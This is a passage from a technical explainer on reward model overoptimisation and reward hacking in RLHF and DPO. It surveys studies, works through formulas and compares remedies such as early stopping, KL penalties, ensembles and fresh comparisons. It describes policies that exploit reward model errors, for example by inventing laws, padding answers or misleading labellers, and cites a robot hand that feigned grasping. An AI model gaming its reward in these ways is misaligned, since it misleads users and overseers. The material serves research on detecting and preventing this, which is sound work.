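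Real answers differ in quality, so selection also finds better ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the errors are normal and independent of quality. The share of a high score that reflects real quality is then

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, 80% of the gain in score is a real gain in quality. In this case, more selection always improves the answers, but quality rises by less than the score.

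True quality falls only if the relation between score and quality changes as optimisation shifts the responses. For example, longer answers might have been better throughout the labelled data, where none ran past a page. A reward model that learned "longer is better" would also give high scores to five-page answers, which nobody wants. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline they measured comes from this kind of failure outside the range of the training data.

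### The experiment with a gold reward model

Measuring the decline with people would take a huge number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model, a six-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

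On average, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Individual prompts follow this pattern less closely. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

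Gao and colleagues describe the average curves with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, whose average gold score they set to zero:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gold score, and a and b are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods. A larger a raises the score at every distance, and a larger b makes the decline begin sooner.

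For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the peak score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the peak occurs.) The score returns to zero at d = a/b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 0.9 when d = 3, or 9 nats, and returns to zero when d = 6, or 36 nats.

Reaching 9 nats takes about 22,000 answers per prompt, and reaching 36 nats would take more than 10¹⁶. A company that uses best-of-n would run out of computing power long before it lost the whole gain. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

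For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is a − b − b·log d. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d, and falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, it peaks at 0.82 when d = 2.7 (a KL divergence of 7.4 nats) and returns to zero when d = 7.4 (about 55 nats).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking only at results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinite slope, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated less well.

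KL values from reinforcement learning and best-of-n aren't comparable. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to achieve the same gain, and also to do the same damage. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting quality, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

### How model size and data move the peak

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Small changes in b matter because b appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. In the example above, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 55 and raises the peak score from 0.82 to 1.48.

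Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score surprisingly peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tried only these two sizes, so the result is suggestive at best.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold scores and reduced the decline, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

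In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to pick the best of n responses to new prompts, for n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

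Their explanation again involves picking the highest of many draws, but here true quality varies. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the data can at most identify the best of these. If quality is normal with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M responses beats the average by at most σ√(2 log 2M). A separate argument shows that a policy K nats from the reference can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise it by only 12%.

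The formula is less certain than its good fit suggests. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues also used 300 comparisons per prompt throughout and added data only by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better coverage of inputs. A company that collects a few comparisons on each of many prompts could see a different curve.

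### Why a small average error is not enough

Making the reward model very accurate may not avoid the problem. Suppose a reward model scores replies from 0 to 1 and is exactly right about all of them except those that cite a law that doesn't exist. These are worth 0 but score 1, higher than any other reply. The reference policy writes one such reply in every 10,000.

The root mean squared error on the reference policy's replies is only √0.0001, or 0.01, yet best-of-100 will return an invented law for 1% of prompts, best-of-1,000 for about 10% and best-of-10,000 for 63%. If the reward model had instead scored replies worth 1 as 0, this error would be the same, but the damage would be negligible, because selection would only pass over a few good replies.

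Fluri and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A sufficiently small error on the data guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed error, however small, optimisation can still produce a bad policy under some realistic data distributions. Similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near its reference. In the example, if invented laws were 100 times rarer, the root mean squared error would fall to 0.001, but enough optimisation would still find them.

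Where a reward model's errors fall in the quality range matters more than their average size. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates the win rate at each KL divergence for reward models with errors in different parts of that range. When the errors were among the highest-scoring responses, the win rate looked acceptable at small divergences but collapsed at larger ones. The paper concludes that a reward model can guide reinforcement learning well if it ranks the best responses correctly, even if it is inaccurate on lower-quality ones.

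A held-out accuracy of 72% is an average over mostly ordinary replies, so it is weak evidence about the replies that training will favour. To get better evidence, the company could take a set of prompts, sample several hundred replies to each, keep the few that score highest, and have people compare those.

### DPO overoptimises too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They set the KL constraint at seven strengths and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

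With all three methods, performance rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. Under loose constraints, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data and got worse with further training. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

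The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for either exact curve.

The usual training statistics were not useful warning signs. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking the comparisons had little or no correlation with the quality of its summaries. For IPO, the correlation was weak, and it arose only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss predicted quality no better. These results support Fluri and colleagues' point in practice, although GPT-4 rather than a person judged the quality.

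Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the cause differs from that in ordinary RLHF. DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the data, so it leaves the probability of all other responses largely unconstrained. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equal probability, one labeller prefers A to B, and another prefers B to A. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy also gives A and B equal probability, whether it gives them 50% each or gives them 5% each and the other 90% to an answer C that no labeller has seen. In a small artificial problem, all three methods moved substantial probability to outputs that were absent from the data.

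*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why DPO models rank answers less well than explicit reward models. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. A DPO model's implicit score comes from the probabilities of the particular words in the answer. Training it to prefer "You can claim it back" makes those words more likely. Because the probabilities at each position must sum to one, "You may recover it" can become less likely even though it means the same thing.

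In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four sentences that express agreement over four that express disagreement. On paraphrases of these sentences, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing. The difference was smaller in a more realistic test, where they trained both types on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with one to eight billion parameters.

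| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, so they aren't worse at every kind of generalisation. But optimisation mostly changes how a policy words its answers to familiar questions, which resembles the second row more than the third. If so, implicit reward models generalise worst to the shift that DPO training produces.

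Razin and colleagues also rule out the popular alternative explanation that a DPO model ranks badly because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward models identified the correct route in 99.3% of new cases, slightly more than the explicit ones, even though they could not write a single correct route.

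### Comparing scores with fresh preferences

To check for overoptimisation during training, the company can save the policy at intervals and compare each saved version's predicted and actual win rates against the reference policy, as before. The figures below are invented.

| Updates | Win rate predicted from scores | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 58% |
| 200 | 68% | 63% |
| 300 | 75% | 64% |
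| 400 | 81% | 60% |

People like the version after 300 updates best. Confirming that the next version is worse would take about 2,300 comparisons of each, because the difference is only four points. Detecting the gap between the predicted 81% and the actual 60% in the last row would take only about 40. Comparing predicted and actual win rates therefore gives an early warning that needs few comparisons.

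A gap alone doesn't prove that quality has fallen, because selection for random errors opens a gap even while the answers are improving, as in the second and third rows. If the gap grows, the company can buy the larger sample, or stop early and accept a slightly less optimised assistant.

Comparing the scores of different reward models cannot replace fresh judgements. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used three reward models to pick the best of up to 405 answers from two small Gemma language models. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model gave its own picks the highest scores, but the gold reward model gave those picks the lowest.

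Accuracy can begin to fall very early in training, even as the reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal-reasoning model through reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That is only 14 fewer right answers, but a larger test after training confirmed the decline. The model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of the 320 questions and from wrong to right on four.

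At step 45 the KL divergence was about 0.007 nats, roughly a thousandth of the distance at which the reinforcement-learning curve in the worked example peaks. A small divergence therefore doesn't prove that a policy is safe from overoptimisation. The distance at which quality peaks depends on the reward and the task, so a figure from one project can't serve as a limit in another.

### Signs in the responses themselves

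Some signs of this shift can be detected without new labels. The legal model's answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon, while their accuracy fell. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The equivalent for the tenants' assistant is the reassuring opening, and counting the replies that began that way would have revealed its spread.

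A count like this works only for features that someone has thought to count. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model* suggests a more general signal. The paper compared a policy's internal states on overoptimised and normal responses, and found that the patterns of similarity differed clearly between the two groups. The researchers already knew which responses were overoptimised, so a company would have to test whether the signal also identifies unknown cases.

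Responses may also become more alike, as Kirk and colleagues found for text, and the effect can be much stronger in other media. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) reports that one reinforcement-learning method made the diversity of an image generator's output collapse rapidly while optimising a beauty score. To detect this in text, the company can sample ten answers to each prompt in a fixed set at every checkpoint and measure how similar the answers to the same prompt are.

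Neither greater length nor greater similarity is a conclusive sign, since longer answers may be more complete, and answers may become more alike because the policy has stopped giving bad ones. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), responses grew longer during reinforcement learning without any sign of reward hacking. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the reward model slightly underestimated the policy's accuracy throughout.

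That result also bears on another sign of the shift, a fall in the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses. Ackermann and colleagues' theory gives good reason to expect such a fall, but few studies seem to have measured it directly against fresh human labels. The run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows that a reward can stay reliable while the policy changes, but the conditions were favourable. The tasks had definite answers, the run was short, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers compared in training, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which left the policy little to learn from.

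For routine monitoring, Liu and colleagues recommend tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among checkers, and responses that combine an unusually high reward with weak support from independent checks. The last is the most useful for the tenants' assistant. If the company sends the 50 highest-scoring replies to a housing lawyer each week, the lawyer will be reviewing the replies where selection for high reward is most likely to have concentrated the reward model's errors.

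### What gold reward models cannot show about people

A gold reward model is convenient partly because it gives the same answer the same score every time, while people get tired and change their minds. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as better, however small the difference. Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. The peak still grew in much the same way with more data, but the noise was random, and people's mistakes often have a pattern.

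Systematic mistakes matter because optimisation can exploit them. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. When a gold reward model provides the labels, its score defines true quality, so a response that this model wrongly scores highly counts as a success. When people provide the labels, a policy could keep scoring better on them while getting better at misleading the labellers.

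The riddle about holes shows that the gold model can score a poor answer above a sensible one. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy gave its highest score to a sentence describing a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored that sentence 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, though few people would agree with that ranking.

Gold and proxy models may also share blind spots. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both used the GPT-3 architecture, and the researchers warn that correlation between reward models could make the results unrepresentative. A flaw common to both models would not appear as a gap between their scores, so such experiments could make overoptimisation look milder than it is when people judge the outputs.

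Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for policies that can. Much more capable models now exist, so applying the 2022 curves to them is risky. The general shape, a rise followed by a fall, has recurred with other models and training methods. Estimating the height and position of the peak for a particular assistant requires judgements from its own users.

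## Choosing a remedy for optimisation-induced shift

Suppose fresh judgements show that people prefer last week's version of the tenants' assistant, even though the reward model scores the current version higher than ever. The easiest remedies keep the policy closer to the reference and leave the reward model unchanged. If they give up too much quality, the company has to make the reward model more reliable on the replies the policy now writes.

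### Stopping early

The company can release an earlier saved version. In the invented figures above, people liked the version after 300 updates best, so the company would discard the later ones. This takes no further training and works whatever errors the reward model makes. The company has to use people's comparisons to choose the version, because the reward model gives the last version the highest score. It doesn't need to find the exact peak, since quality changes little nearby and a slightly earlier version is almost as good.

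Stopping early does not undo what the policy has already learned. If 30% of replies open with reassurance when training stops after 300 updates, users will still get those replies. The company also loses any real improvements from later training.

### Strengthening the KL penalty

Alternatively, the company can raise β and train again, but this shrinks the improvements along with the flaws, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a score is deserved. Suppose a reassuring opening earns an undeserved 0.5 points and a correct deadline earns a deserved 0.5. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of each by 148. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by only 2.7.

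*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss in performance using a gold reward model, with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. Training against a single proxy reward model required a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.2 to prevent a decline, and the final policy was considerably worse than with a looser penalty.

The way developers compute the penalty can also weaken it. Tang and colleagues analyse clipping, a common practice that limits the log ratio between the two policies' probabilities so that rare replies do not destabilise training. With a limit of 5, a reply that has become a million times more likely receives the same penalty as one that has become about 148 times more likely. Clipping reduces noise, but it makes the penalty differ from the intended one, and more data will not correct this.

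A more basic problem arises if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors make the score heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better for users than the reference policy.

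Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The reference policy writes a reply with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times, and those errors average 1,500. A policy that writes such replies once in 200 times, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises its average score by 7.5 points. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.07 nats, so even with β at 0.5 the penalty is less than 0.04 points. Using errors above a million, the policy could gain the same 7.5 points by changing one reply in 200,000, at a divergence of 0.00014 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.07 nats could raise the average error by at most about 0.4.

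This result shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on text written by a language model looked roughly normal. Scores on random text were ambiguous for the larger reward model, though consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that the larger reward model would score highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. That is good evidence against enormous errors in these two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text.

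Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty keeps improving true quality when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors depend on quality. They give an example in which such dependence limits the gains even though the errors are light-tailed. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 for replies within one standard deviation of average quality, and the reward model is exactly right for all others. Among replies that score above 5, the mediocre ones outnumber the excellent ones by more than 10,000 to one. Even if the threshold is raised further, the average quality of the selected replies stays less than one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

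Capping the scores is an easy way to guard against enormous errors, and the company should probably do it. However, a cap would not correct an undeserved bonus of 0.5 points, because that is well within the normal range of scores.

### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, comparing them can expose replies that only one of them overrates. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

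Mean: R = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ

Worst case: R = min Rᵢ

Uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ · variance

Here k is the number of reward models, and λ sets how strongly their disagreement counts against a reply. Suppose five reward models score two answers to the deposit question, one of which cites a law that doesn't exist.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
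| Invented law | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 4.2 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Sound advice | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

One faulty score is enough to make the invented law win on the mean, but it loses under both cautious rules.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the cautious rules prevented any visible decline under best-of-n sampling, for n up to 12,500. Taking the mean did not prevent a decline when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. A penalty with β at 0.01 was enough to eliminate it and barely reduced quality, whereas a single reward model needed a β twenty times larger. The company should therefore use an ensemble to loosen the penalty, but keep some penalty in place.

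Worst-case scoring can fail because reward scores have no fixed zero point. One of the five models may score every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others do. It then always supplies the minimum, and the ensemble acts as a single reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

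### Why ensembles miss shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues also tested how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five copies of a language model, differing only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time. They disagreed more as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

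Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more, but partly because they made the same mistakes, overestimating the quality of one another's top choices. So ensembles from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles that differed only in later training, and both did better than single reward models.

Neither kind of ensemble removed errors that all its members shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, perhaps because a short summary has less room for mistakes. Policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

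The arithmetic explains why. If every member gives reassuring openings an undeserved 0.5 points, the mean and the minimum both rise by 0.5 and the variance stays the same. More generally, if the members' errors each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With a correlation of 0.6 between ensemble members, five members reduce the variance by 32%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 40%. Members that learn from the same labels will share any error the labels contain. If labellers tended to pick longer answers without reading them closely, training each member with a different random seed won't remove that bias.

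Eisenstein and colleagues' most effective ensembles require several pretraining runs, which few companies could justify for this purpose. Building reward models on different developers' base models might provide some of the same variety. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that use less computing power. They attach several scoring heads or small adapters to one shared network, or average the weights of several reward models into one. But the more the members have in common, the more errors they are likely to share.

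*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also argues that ensembles cannot eliminate reward hacking without further information about responses outside the training data. Training five reward models on the same comparisons provides no more evidence about reassuring replies than training one.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

The most direct way to get that evidence is to have people compare replies from the current policy. If 5% of the reference policy's replies open with reassurance, about 95 of every 1,000 comparisons between its replies will pair a reassuring reply with a plain one. If training has raised that share to 40% in the current policy, about 480 of every 1,000 comparisons will. Retraining on the current policy's replies therefore gives the reward model about five times as much evidence on that feature.

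The policy's outputs will shift again once the company trains it against the new reward model, so one round of retraining may not be enough. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they drew pairs of responses from the latest policy for 1,000 instructions, labelled them with a gold reward model, trained a new proxy reward model and optimised a policy against it. They varied what each round carried over from the previous ones.

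Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best, partly because by the fourth round it had four times as much data as in the first. The source of the responses also matters. Training on only the newest labels kept the amount of data constant but still prevented the collapse seen in the first round, when gold scores turned negative at KL divergences beyond about 200 nats.

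Pooling the labels assumes that people's judgements have stayed the same. A gold reward model applies a fixed standard, so these experiments could not reveal the harm from mixing labels made under old and new standards. The company should relabel some old pairs before pooling the labels.

Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy and found that restarting from the reference policy in every round was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had overoptimised. In one version, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the same kind of labels had produced steady improvement when the policy restarted each round. Long optimisation had left the policy with too little variety in its responses for training to find better ones. Starting partway between the old starting point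 and the latest policy helped, but it did not rescue runs that had overoptimised badly.

For the tenants' assistant, the company should therefore use the 89% reassuring policy to generate comparisons and then discard it, because its main use is to show where the old reward model went wrong.

Combining the reward models from successive rounds added little when they had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, it worked nearly as well as pooling all the data. Most of the improvement came within the first three rounds, and every design still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth. All the models were far smaller than current assistants, for which the number of useful rounds may differ.

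Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and they will not correct the reward model if the policy has learned to mislead the labellers. Because of the expense, several groups have looked for ways to update the reward model without new labels.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble the current policy's outputs.

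To see why this could help, suppose a reply's quality depends only on its length L in pages and equals 4L − L². Quality rises up to two pages and then falls. The reward model can only learn a straight line. If the reference policy's replies are spread evenly around an average of one page, the best straight line has a slope of +2, so longer replies score higher. Reinforcement learning then lengthens the replies until they average three pages. For those replies, the best straight line has a slope of −2, but the reward model still scores longer replies higher.

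A million more comparisons of replies from the reference policy would only make the estimate of the +2 slope more precise. In practice, no reward model represents human judgement exactly, so Ackermann and colleagues argue that the problem is general.

Their correction multiplies the loss for each comparison by

w = [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] · [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]

where A and B are the two responses, π is the current policy and π_ref is the policy that wrote them. The prompt's probability and the labeller's choice cancel, because neither has changed. With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss on old comparisons gives the same reward model as minimising the ordinary loss on new ones.

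Suppose again that training has raised the share of reassuring openings from 5% to 40% and left the replies otherwise unchanged. A reassuring reply has a ratio of 8, and a plain one has a ratio of about 0.63. The weights for 10,000 old comparisons are as follows.

| Pair | Number | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reassuring | 25 | 64 | 16% |
| One of each | 950 | 5.05 | 48% |
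| Both plain | 9,025 | 0.40 | 36% |

The shares match what the company would get by labelling current replies. But 25 comparisons now carry 16% of the weight, so a few careless labels could badly skew the results. These 10,000 comparisons are worth about 780 equally weighted ones, by the estimate used earlier for reweighting prompts.

The loss of information is much worse with whole texts than with two categories. At a KL divergence of 5 nats, the average squared weight is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. By the same estimate, 10,000 comparisons would be worth less than one. The guarantee that Ackermann and colleagues prove has the same weakness, because its error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

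They therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a power η between 0 and 1, which reduces noise but sacrifices some correctness. They also retrain the reward model only occasionally. After training the first reward model, they train the policy on 100,000 samples. They then compute the weights, retrain the reward model, move the KL penalty's reference to the current policy and continue training. They move the reference because the reward model should now be most accurate around the current policy.

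### What the experiments support

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation task, using a gold reward model both to label the data and to judge the results. They measured the win rate, which is the share of posts for which the gold model scored a policy's summary above the reference summary in the data. Over three seeds with a one-billion-parameter model, standard training reached a win rate of 62.9%. The corrected method reached 71.4% with two reward models in succession and 73.6% with three.

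It also beat standard training on summaries with three other models, in one case by 28 points. On chatbot instructions, the gains were only three or four points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Training took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for the standard method, and answers became slightly less varied.

These results are strong evidence that the whole procedure works better than standard training in this setting, but much weaker evidence that the weights are responsible, because the procedure changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues isolated some of these changes in runs with one seed.

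| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| With reset of the optimiser and value estimates | 60.0% |
| With the KL reference moved, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| Full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without correcting the reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The full method with two reward models adds only about one point more, well within the variation between seeds in the main experiment. Weakening the original KL penalty also improved standard training, but it did not match the full method.

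The flattening was so strong that the weights could have little effect. The language-model experiments used an η of 0.001, so a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times more likely (a log ratio of 100 nats) would get a weight of e^0.1, or about 1.1. The main experiments also compared the current policy with a mixture of the two policies, which limits the weight to 10 before flattening. By the published formula, no pair could then have a weight above about 1.002, though pairs that had become much less likely could still have weights somewhat below 1.

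A test of other exponents also showed no clear benefit from stronger weighting. Without the mixture, win rates were 74.3% at an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03. All beat standard training at 64.4%, but the differences between them look more like chance than a trend.

The most useful missing comparison is a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights. Retraining might help by itself, because a policy that has learned to exploit one reward model's quirks is then trained against one with different quirks, much as in an ensemble. Without such a run, readers cannot tell how much of the remaining gain comes from the correction.

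The theory has better support in a small artificial problem, where the policy chose a point in two dimensions and the reward model had only four hidden units. Ackermann and colleagues used the weights without flattening them in this problem. Each corrected reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum while standard training stalled. Importance weighting can therefore work where the two policies overlap enough, but this result doesn't establish whether it helps much with long texts.

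The benefit of moving the reference also seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' finding that continuing from an optimised policy is risky. The results may differ because Ackermann and colleagues used a much stronger KL penalty (β of 0.05, compared with 0.0001), which may have left their policies in better condition at the start of each round. The reward scales differed, so the two values are not strictly comparable. A company that moves the reference should first check with human evaluators that the current policy is still improving.

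### Letting the models supply the labels

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) creates new comparisons automatically. It first improves the policy with DPO, using responses that the reward model ranked. For each prompt in a separate set, it then draws one response from the old policy and one from the new, and labels the new one as better. The reward model trains on these pairs, and the policy trains again with the updated reward model.

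The labels are based on the assumption that training improved the policy, which overoptimisation makes doubtful. Suppose the share of replies with reassuring openings rose from 5% to 40% because the reward model gave them an undeserved bonus of 0.5 points. In 38% of the new pairs, the new policy's reply is reassuring and the old one's is plain, while the reverse is true in only 3%. The labels therefore favour the reassuring reply in 93% of the pairs where only one reply is reassuring. A reward model fitted to these labels alone would raise the bonus from 0.5 to about 2.5.

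Shi and colleagues keep the policy checkpoint that wins most often against the previous policy, and they discard pairs in which the supposedly better response scores much lower than the other. Both precautions rely on the existing reward model's scores, so neither would catch an error already present in those scores.

The method nevertheless did well in their tests. It raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions with GPT-4 as judge, from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated DPO without updates to the reward model reached 47.2%. The updated reward model also improved on a standard test of reward models, so the self-made labels were evidently right often enough to help. The starting reward model was among the best of its size, and a company with a weaker one would probably gain less. Answers on AlpacaEval 2 also grew 12% longer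 between the first and second policy updates, which is a reason to have people check them.

*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more cautious method, MetaRM, which trains the reward model to separate new responses more clearly while still fitting the original human comparisons. Dou and colleagues report that this improves alignment over repeated rounds. Unlike Mutual-Taught's self-made pairs, the old labels limit how far the reward model can drift. Still, a wider gap between two scores is useful only if the better response has the higher one. If the old comparisons contain little information about reassurance, MetaRM could widen the score gaps between more and less reassuring responses without ranking them more accurately.

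### Comparing the remedies

The remedies can be combined. An ensemble with a light KL penalty needs no new labels, and disagreements among its members can help the company choose which current replies to send to labellers. A few hundred fresh comparisons are worth collecting even with methods that need no new labels, because those methods provide no way to detect a mistake they have reinforced.

| Remedy | Cost | What it assumes about coverage | When to prefer it |
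|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early | Comparisons of a few saved versions | The old data were good enough up to the chosen version | Release is close and an earlier version is acceptable |
| Strengthen the KL penalty | A training run for each value tried, and some lost improvement | The reward model is reliable near the reference and makes no enormous errors | A small change from the reference policy is enough |
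| Use an ensemble | Training and running several reward models | Where data are thin, the reward models disagree | Errors vary between reward models and labels are scarce |
| Collect fresh comparisons | New labels and another training run each round | The new sample contains the replies that training now favours | All the reward models share an error, or mistakes are costly |
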